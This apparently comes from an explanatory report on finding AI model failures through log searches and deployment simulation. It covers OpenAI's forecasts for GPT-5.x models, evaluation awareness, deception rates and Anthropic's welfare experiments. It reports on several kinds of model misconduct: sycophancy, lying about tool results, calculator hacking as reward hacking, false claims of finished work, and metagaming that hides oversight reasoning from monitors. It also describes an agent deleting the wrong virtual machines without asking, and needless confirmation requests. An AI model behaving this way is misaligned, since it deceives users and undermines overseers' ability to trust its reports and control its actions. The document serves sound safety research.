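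OpenAI has also developed a test for such conversations, called MentalHealthBench. The company introduced it in September 2026 after working with more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries, according to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida*. It assesses whether a chatbot gathers enough information, respects the user's ability to decide and recognises when someone needs professional help.

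Repeating Anthropic's log study would not show whether less sycophantic advice leads to better decisions. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, for instance from family, friends or professionals. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance from Claude, to learn whose advice they followed.

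## Replaying ChatGPT conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Anthropic's researchers searched Claude's conversations for sycophancy, a fault they already knew to look for. Developers also need to find faults that nobody has thought of, ideally before they release a new model. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI researchers published two methods that help with this. In one, they searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the model had done something wrong. In the other, they had unreleased models answer messages that users had sent to older ones, which produced forecasts they could check after the release.

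### Following the user's mood

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) started from the idea that people react when a chatbot fails them, even if they don't complain. Graders, who were not given a list of faults to look for, read past conversations from users whose settings allowed it and picked out those in which the user's mood worsened. They then considered whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, quoted the evidence and described the fault. Models clustered these diagnoses to find common themes.

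In one conversation, a user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicenter was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake somewhere else. The user questioned this several times, but ChatGPT repeated its answer, relied on outdated sources and claimed there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area.

Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether it should remove certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking what the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. A grader that read only ChatGPT's answer could easily have missed the mistake, but the user's reply made it obvious.

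Researchers could turn the Excel case into a controlled test by writing pairs of deletion requests, one ambiguous and one explicit, and counting how often the model asks a question or picks the option that can't be undone. Sheahan reports no such experiment.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Searching for worsening moods is therefore useful, but it misses many violations. If mood worsened in one conversation in ten, and these conversations were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would account for only about 18% of all violations. The search works worst for faults that users enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users tended to approve of conversations that put their own judgment at risk, and a search for worsening moods would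 miss most of these.

The twofold difference may also have other causes. Long conversations give the model more chances to break a rule and the user more chances to get annoyed. Angry users often explain what went wrong, which makes a violation easier for a grader to spot.

### How good were the graders?

Sheahan tested the graders on conversations that human experts had labeled, drawn from real use and from red-teaming. The graders rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of o3, an older OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the still older o1. GPT-5 also had the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

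F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

These results show which model makes the best grader, but not how often its flags are right in ordinary traffic, because Sheahan deliberately made problems more common in the test set than they are in real use. Suppose a grader catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. If half of the conversations contain a problem, 94% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 0.86. If only 1% do, 14% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 0.24.

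The clustered diagnoses also matched known differences between models. For instance, the graders found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and had a less colloquial tone, which many users had complained about. This is good evidence that the graders respond to real differences. But people already knew about these differences, so the match doesn't show how many unknown failures the graders miss.

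Some discoveries also involved luck. One user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The graders flagged the conversation because they mistook the distress in the message for the user's own, though the diagnosis that followed was reasonable.

### Moving the search to before the release

Sheahan's method can find a failure only after users have encountered it. Williams and colleagues, including Sheahan, developed a method called deployment simulation to look for failures earlier.

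Suppose Marta, the bakery owner, had asked GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT about her lease. It told her that the lease allowed the rent increase, and she insisted that it didn't. The researchers now want to know how the unreleased GPT-5.4 will behave.

They first randomly sample users' messages from recent conversations. For each message, they keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. If they draw Marta's protest, the prefix contains her lease, her request, GPT-5.2's objection and the protest. Sampling by message gives long conversations more weight, as in some of the Clio analyses.

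GPT-5.4 then writes the next answer. It might give in where GPT-5.2 stood firm, or the reverse. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that the researchers don't yet track, and they add any important ones to their list. They write a grader prompt for each item on the list and freeze it so that they can't later adjust the measurement to fit the results. The share of simulated answers that a grader flags is the forecast for that behavior. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

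In symbols, r(X → Y) is the rate of a behavior when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y, and r(X) is the rate when people actually use X. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is then

r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4 → 5.2)

Anthropic's prefilled test of Opus 4.7 used only conversations that had gone wrong. OpenAI's random sample also includes the many that went well, so its results can be used to estimate how common a behavior will be. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones.

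The simulation covers only one answer per prefix, so if GPT-5.4 gives in, we don't learn whether Marta then asks for a more aggressive letter. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Still, a fault that builds up over dozens of exchanges would show up in the simulation mainly when the old model had already started it in the prefix. The simulation could miss such a fault if only the new model has it.

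The comparison after release also cannot reveal a bad grader. If a grader wrongly flags 200 in every 100,000 answers and the behavior never occurs, the forecast and the measured rate will both be 200 per 100,000, even though the true rate is zero.

### Using the text itself

Replaying a conversation requires the user's actual messages, which Clio's cluster summaries don't include. OpenAI's researchers therefore used de-identified conversations and published only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons.

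The two companies protect privacy at different points. Anthropic's analysts can study conversations from people who never agreed to share them for research, but they see only descriptions of groups of conversations. OpenAI asks for permission and keeps nearly all the text. Removing Marta's name and her bakery's name would hide her from most readers, though her landlord might still recognise a dispute over an 18% rent increase.

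Removing details can also distort the results. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 this way in April 2026, it seemed to present made-up facts as true more often than GPT-5.4. The company suspected that its software for removing personal information had caused false alarms and might have affected the two models differently.

### The forecasts and what happened

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behavior, of which eleven concerned content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate and sexual material, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they froze their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, which came from the second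 and third weeks of public use.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as flags per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
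| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool such as web search returned or inventing a result. It correctly predicted that the rate would triple, which a developer would want to know before a release. However, it did not predict that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

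OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, the tests that OpenAI uses in its system cards and in release decisions. These tests use real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and cover nine of the forbidden-content categories. Over three releases, the real rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

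The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that method could not predict any change. This is a weakness of a fixed test that models have learned to pass, but much of the simulation's advantage therefore comes from one category. The simulation's only mistake was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of about a third and the real rate rose by two-thirds.

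Across all 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether a behavior is rare or common. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so using the old rates as the forecast also produces a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

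### The forecast of no change

The team had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, and it did not. They scored each forecast using the probability it gave to the observed result. If K of N answers showed the behavior and the forecast rate was p, the penalty per answer is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The penalty is smallest when p equals the observed rate. The simulation had a smaller penalty than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger.

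The researchers tested the difference by reversing the sign of each category's result in every possible combination. If neither method is better, each combination is equally likely. About 66% of the combinations favored the simulation at least as strongly as the observed results did (p = 0.66), so the results provide no evidence that the simulation was better.

This scoring rule gives common behaviors far more weight. The penalty for missing by a factor of two is about 100 times as large for a behavior that occurs 200 times in 100,000 answers as for one that occurs twice. Fabricated facts therefore had a large influence. Without that category, the simulation would have had a smaller average penalty than the no-change forecast, though dropping a category after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of registering the test. The team had also registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts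 as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was until they corrected the error.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when behavior changed. It was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. They attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the real change is small.

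This comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that much. Before a release, nobody knows which categories these will be. A developer has to decide whether to trust a predicted increase, and the simulation also predicted changes that didn't happen.

The researchers had also predicted that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than estimates from Challenging Prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, and the average difference was barely significant after the late correction, which meant the result no longer counted as confirmatory. But Challenging Prompts was a weak baseline, because the team converted its scores to rates by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed all the prompts about non-violent crime, so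 the line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

The remaining prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior in more than about 0.003% of answers. The audit of real conversations found none. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the audit can detect new kinds of misbehavior, and the only evidence that it can comes from one earlier failure.

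### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. If Marta had asked what other bakeries in Uppsala pay in rent, the model might have used the tool to add some numbers and then answered as if it had looked up the rents. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behavior the researchers tracked in GPT-5.1. OpenAI listed it in the GPT-5.4 system card as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

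Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training in a way its developers didn't intend. A test for the behavior would have been easy to write, but only for someone who already suspected it.

To find out whether the automated audit could have caught calculator hacking, the team had GPT-5.1 answer prefixes from GPT-5 conversations. The behavior appeared in the new answers, and the audit would have revealed it before GPT-5.1's release. The old conversations only had to include ordinary requests that gave GPT-5.1 an opportunity for calculator hacking, even if they contained no examples of it.

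This is the best evidence that the method can discover something new, but the researchers knew about calculator hacking before they ran the test. It was also relatively common and occurred within a single answer, so it was easier to find than many other failures would be. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. They found no other significant new misalignment in these ChatGPT releases to use as a second test.

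The same behavior produced the largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a sample of 100,000 answers, that gap would be too large to explain by chance. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when it had become three times as common.

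The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They suspect the main cause was that they used different software to generate the answers, which they say they have since fixed. This is plausible, because if the simulated browser tool worked a little differently, GPT-5.4 may have had less reason or opportunity to misuse it.

### Separating two sources of error

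A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The prefixes and the model were then the same as in real use, so a perfect simulation would reproduce the real rate. The total error is the product of two ratios:

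r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first ratio on the right is the environment error. The second is the prefix error, which reflects the change from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5).

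This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the two errors can cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be right by accident and may fail for the next model. This is a reason to publish both errors even when the forecast looks accurate.

The prefix error was small partly because the models were similar. People may bring quite different tasks to a model that is much more capable than its predecessor, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work in that case.

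Behavior also varies while a single model is in use, and in the median category, rates varied more during that time than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' background instructions during this time, so users were not the only possible cause. The researchers concluded that they should probably have taken prefixes from only the latest conversations.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

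The environment is much harder to reproduce when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other systems, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls in one session. By the time researchers replay the session, the files and systems have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets.

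Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. When the tested model issued a command, the simulator wrote the response the real system would probably have given. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

A simulator that has to invent every response soon produces implausible ones, so the team gave it four kinds of help:

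- the original session, so that an identical command can get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can safely run many commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

In the test of realism, GPT-5.4 received the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the extra help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

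The low starting figure shows that the discriminator could recognise a poor simulation. But GPT-5.4 also played the simulator, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The team had also revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to make it more convincing, while strengthening the discriminator's instructions. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the discriminator, simulated sessions won 42% of the time. Sol may have been better at detecting fakes, or the simulation may have been less realistic for Sol's sessions.

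A session can also look realistic and still give the wrong rate of misbehavior. The team checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, and the rates were similar to those in real use. This check is easiest to pass when the model roughly repeats what it did before, because the simulator can then copy the original responses. When a new model acts very differently, the simulator can copy less from the original session, and new kinds of misbehavior are most likely to appear in these cases.

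### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but it has not always compared its forecasts with the real rates afterward. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then changed its simulation so much that, according to OpenAI, a fair comparison was not possible. A developer that keeps improving its method will often face this problem, but it could keep a copy of the old version and run it once more after the release.

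For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of Sol with one of GPT-5.5, using the same kind of prefixes for both, so any bias that affects both models equally cancels out. The comparison suggested that Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 overall, but 40% more sexual content. OpenAI described four changes across the forbidden-content and misalignment categories as significant at the 10% level, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If it tracked about 20 categories, as in the earlier study, chance alone could have produced up to two of these changes.

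The simulation of Sol contained no calculator hacking. Given the error with GPT-5.4, this is only moderate evidence that the behavior is gone, although the simulation has improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for misaligned behavior was a factor of 1.5.

For coding agents, the simulations forecast that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. In one case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the deletion commands on three others without asking. OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome together, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance, but it suggests that tool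 simulation can predict a real change.

The latest results may partly reflect graders missing more misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behavior have relied heavily on this reasoning. If they caught 90% of Sol's misbehavior but only 45% of Astra's, they would correctly flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally often.

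Nothing published suggests a drop that large. OpenAI found the decline in monitorability largely in tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and its other tests also showed Astra staying within its authorized limits more often than Sol. Researchers could check the comparison by having people review a sample of unflagged sessions from both models. The reviewers would look at the commands each model ran and the files it changed, and would not rely on its reasoning.

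## Evaluation awareness: a laboratory finding checked against real use

Researchers first studied evaluation awareness in the laboratory, where they noticed models reasoning about whether they were in a test and found that this could change the models' behavior. They then searched ChatGPT conversations to learn how often such reasoning occurs in ordinary use.

### Models that think about the test

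Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that in 48% of test samples GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 occasionally wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to OpenAI, this reasoning affected how often o3 misbehaved.

If models act on such thoughts, good test results are harder to trust. OpenAI trained a version of o3 to consider a set of rules against scheming before it acted, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that the results may be confounded, because models can also get better at recognising tests.

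In a post from March 2026, OpenAI traced the habit to a stage of o3's training that rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The model did not become significantly better at telling tests from real conversations when researchers asked it directly, so it had apparently become more inclined to think about tests.

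One controlled comparison suggests that incentives affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. The researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

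All of these conversations really were tests, so researchers needed logs of real use to find out how often a model has such thoughts during ordinary tasks, such as helping someone with a recipe.

### Three measures

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. Suppose Marta, the bakery owner, insists to GPT-5.2 that her lease forbids the rent increase.

To measure detection, the researchers give the whole transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and ask whether it comes from real use or from a test. This shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked. GPT-5.2 may never have made that judgement while answering Marta.

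To measure explicit awareness, a grader searches GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that someone is evaluating the model's alignment, such as "this may be a test of whether I give in".

Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation described to the model. If GPT-5.2 reasons that a grader will probably reward a quotation from the lease, it is metagaming, even if it never considers whether Marta is real. The model may also be wrong about who is watching or what they want.

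### Rates in tests and in real use

The researchers applied each measure to about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations and to between 224,000 and 300,000 simulated ones, in which GPT-5.2 generated new answers to its own users' old messages. They also used a collection of traditional tests.

| Material | Detector calls it a test | Explicit awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
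| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The zeros for capability tests are unsurprising, because the grader looked only for statements about *alignment* tests.

Simulated conversations were much closer to real use than any group of traditional tests, but they did not match it exactly. The rates of explicit awareness correspond to about 54 real cases and 21 simulated ones. If the conversations were independent, chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference. Something in real use apparently prompted these thoughts more often than the simulation did.

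The average for scheming tests depends heavily on a single test. "Sabotage safety eval" supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and GPT-5.2 showed explicit awareness in 44% of its samples and metagaming in 96%. Calculated from the published figures, the rates for the other 14 scheming tests combined are about 2% and 11%. These are still roughly 100 and 90 times as high as in real use, but the averages alone would suggest that explicit awareness was common across the whole set.

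A transcript can also be recognisable as a test when the model doesn't explicitly reason about being tested. In two of the scheming tests, about literature questions and long documents, the detector flagged nearly every transcript as a test, but the graders found no explicit awareness or metagaming.

### What gave the tests away

The detector's chain of thought suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use had similar causes. Many came from people who were informally testing what ChatGPT could do or who wanted help with school assignments, and both kinds of conversation can look exactly like a test.

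The detection rates can show only so much about realism because the real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded Codex, while several of the traditional tests were coding tasks. Some of the gap between 5% and nearly 100% may reflect the difference between chatting and programming. Comparing coding tests with real coding sessions would be fairer. Researchers could also reword an exam question as an ordinary user's message, without changing the problem, and check whether the detector still recognised it as a test.

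### How low are the real rates?

Because metagaming is rare, false positives could account for much of the result. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 0.12%, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce most of that.

OpenAI had people review the flags in separate samples, and the reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT answers and about 0.01% of employees' conversations with Codex. OpenAI cautions against comparing rates between models, so these figures can't be used to correct the 0.12%. They do support the conclusion that metagaming occurs in real use but is rare. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the actual deployment environment.

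Laboratory rates of metagaming are a poor guide to everyday use. The 62% rate in the scheming tests is about 500 times the rate in ChatGPT conversations. The tests are still useful for studying what the reasoning looks like and what triggers it, because 300,000 ordinary conversations contain only a few hundred examples.

If models behave better when they suspect a test, then the less often they suspect one in real use, the more tests will understate how often they misbehave there. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it is metagaming and in 10% when it isn't. If it metagames 62% of the time in tests, researchers will measure a misbehavior rate of 4.4%. In real use, where it hardly ever metagames, the rate will be almost 10% in equally tempting situations.

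Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad behavior. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. OpenAI also tried to shift o3's internal activity towards "evaluation" or "deployment", which made the model behave better in some tests and worse in others. Researchers therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that awareness always improves behavior.

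Williams and colleagues also had graders rate from 0 to 100 how strongly metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 0.08 in real use, 50.5 in scheming tests and 72.7 in reward-hacking tests. These averages include conversations without any metagaming, so the low figure for real use mainly reflects how rare metagaming is there and doesn't show that the reasoning matters less when it does occur.

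### Awareness that a model doesn't write down

Both the explicit-awareness grader and the metagaming grader depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought. If GPT-5.2 treats Marta's message as a test without writing anything about it, neither grader will count the case. The detector can't identify such cases either, because it measures what a separate copy of the model can recognise when asked.

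A model's wording can also make its reasoning about evaluation hard to spot. As o3's training continued, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was judging it. It used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation. OpenAI found such terms only after reading extensively by hand, and a grader that didn't know them could easily miss them.

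A falling rate of metagaming is therefore ambiguous. In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of the training that encouraged metagaming and the release of o3, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. The researchers were still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations.

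The same doubt applies to logs. Using a different grader from the one in the table above, Williams and colleagues found explicit evaluation awareness in 10.3 per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and 2.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The lower rate for GPT-5.4 could reflect less evaluation awareness or less frequent mention of it.

This has become a more practical concern with GPT-6 Astra because its chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to emphasise that the metagaming figures cover only what the model writes. The revised card also separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on metagaming reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result means.

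### Deception outside the laboratory

OpenAI had already applied a laboratory grader to real conversations for a different behavior, deception. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. For instance, a model deceives Marta if it tells her it has read the whole lease when the file failed to open.

In the laboratory, the researchers tempted the model to make such claims by giving it coding tasks it could not complete, disabling its browsing tools, or asking about images they had not included. OpenAI had found that reading a model's chain of thought was a good way to catch misbehavior during training, so it used the same technique on a large set of conversations representative of real use.

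| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

Deception was far less common in the representative conversations, because most people's tools work and their images aren't missing. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 was also smaller there. GPT-5 was deceptive about a tenth as often as o3 when images were missing, but nearly half as often in the representative conversations. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and missing inputs, so the tests covered the situations where training was most likely to help.

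OpenAI estimated that the grader caught 84% of deceptive answers and that 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% comes from an internal collection of deceptive and honest conversations and probably doesn't apply to real use, where honest answers far outnumber deceptive ones.

If the false-positive rate on ordinary answers was 1%, the usual correction gives true rates of about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5's improvement would then be larger than in the raw figures, because the same number of false alarms is a larger share of the lower rate.

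Four months later, laboratory tests and real use gave different results. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images in testing, partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, which left no room to say the image was missing. In real use, however, GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5 and significantly less than GPT-5.1. OpenAI measured this before the full release, in an A/B test that gave some users the new model.

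Rates from different documents are hard to combine. The seven kinds of deception that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.2, from invented facts to false claims of finished work, add up to about 0.9% of answers, or less if some answers fall into several categories. That is well below the 1.6% from another document for the same model, probably because the categories, graders and conversations differed. With the same graders, the total for GPT-5.4 was about 1.1%, which suggests that deception had stopped falling. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates were higher than GPT-5.4's and others lower on representative ChatGPT prompts.

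### When the logs contain no opportunity

People often ask ChatGPT questions that it can't fully answer, so deception has many chances to appear in the logs. Falsifying a safety log is different, because a model can do this only if it has access to one. The rate that a log search measures is a product:

rate in the logs = share of conversations with an opportunity × rate of misbehavior when there is one

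A low result can come from either factor. If researchers search 300,000 conversations with a perfect grader and find no cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.001% on the rate across all conversations. The bound for conversations that offered an opportunity depends on how many of them there were.

| Conversations with an opportunity | Expected number in the sample | Highest misbehavior rate compatible with no cases |
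|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 100% |

The search in the last row provides almost no evidence of how the model would act. Its result of zero helps show what ChatGPT users currently encounter, but it doesn't justify giving the model access to safety logs.

OpenAI's ChatGPT samples are likely to contain few opportunities of this kind. They leave out business customers, employees, Codex and the API, through which other companies build ChatGPT's models into their own software. High-stakes agent tasks are much more likely to occur in this missing traffic. An additional grader could count the conversations in which the misbehavior was possible, and researchers could then report cases per opportunity.

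They can also search logs where the opportunities do occur. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed coding-agent sessions from its own staff and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases, and level 4 never did. The absence of level 4 cases is more informative here than it would be in ChatGPT logs, because these agents could change files and run commands. However, the replay only simulated outside systems.

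To test whether its grader would have noticed serious misbehavior, OpenAI also ran it repeatedly on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated level 3. The grader recognized them 97.6% of the time. If earlier graders had found these transcripts, that figure is probably too high, because the set would not include cases that all the graders missed.

A new kind of misbehavior would be harder to catch. To simulate one, the researchers removed a known category from the grader's instructions and had the grader rate the examples again. It still gave 95% of the level 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. Staff mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they might have missed most of these cases. OpenAI said it was developing further checks to find unusual transcripts with lower ratings.

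Larger samples help, but they can still miss rare behaviors. OpenAI says its simulation experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. For example, if 1% of sessions involve passwords, researchers could draw half their sample from those sessions and weight them at 1% in the final estimate. This method doesn't help if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because the old logs may contain no requests for them.

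In that case researchers have to create the opportunity themselves, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult or impossible tasks to see whether it would go beyond its authorized target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Every case offered an opportunity, so the 0% wasn't due to a lack of opportunities, as it might be in a log search. But OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and says readers should consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

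Researchers could reduce both problems by starting from a real coding session and adding a single opportunity to misbehave, such as a password left in a file. They could then run the detector on both versions. If it classified the edited version as a test more often than the original, the addition would be too conspicuous, and they could revise it before measuring how the model behaves.

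## Apparent distress in Claude: preference experiments and a search of real transcripts

Anthropic has also combined tests and logs to study a more speculative question, whether a model could have interests of its own. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes an assessment of "model welfare", meaning how well or badly things are going for the model, if anything can be good or bad for it. The researchers did not claim to know whether anything can. They measured which tasks Claude chose, which conversations it ended, and when it wrote things that would be signs of distress or happiness in a person.

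The card presents the task choices and the log search as parallel parts of one investigation, rather than as a laboratory finding and a later search for it in real use. It doesn't say which came first. It justifies the log search separately, on the grounds that most people use Claude in settings very unlike the experiments. The order is clear only for the last experiment, in which the researchers let Claude end conversations with simulated users because it had avoided some tasks and had expressed apparent distress in certain conversations.

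### Choosing between tasks

The first experiment used artificial tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type of work and expected impact on the world (positive, neutral or negative). Some were "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and others were "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing". The researchers showed Claude two tasks at a time and told it to complete the one it preferred.

They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Each choice moves points from the rejected task to the chosen one, and a surprising choice moves more points. On the usual chess scale, a task with rating A should win against a task with rating B with probability

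1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a task rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. After 75 rounds, the researchers compared each task with the average rating of the opt-out tasks, which they treated as neutral.

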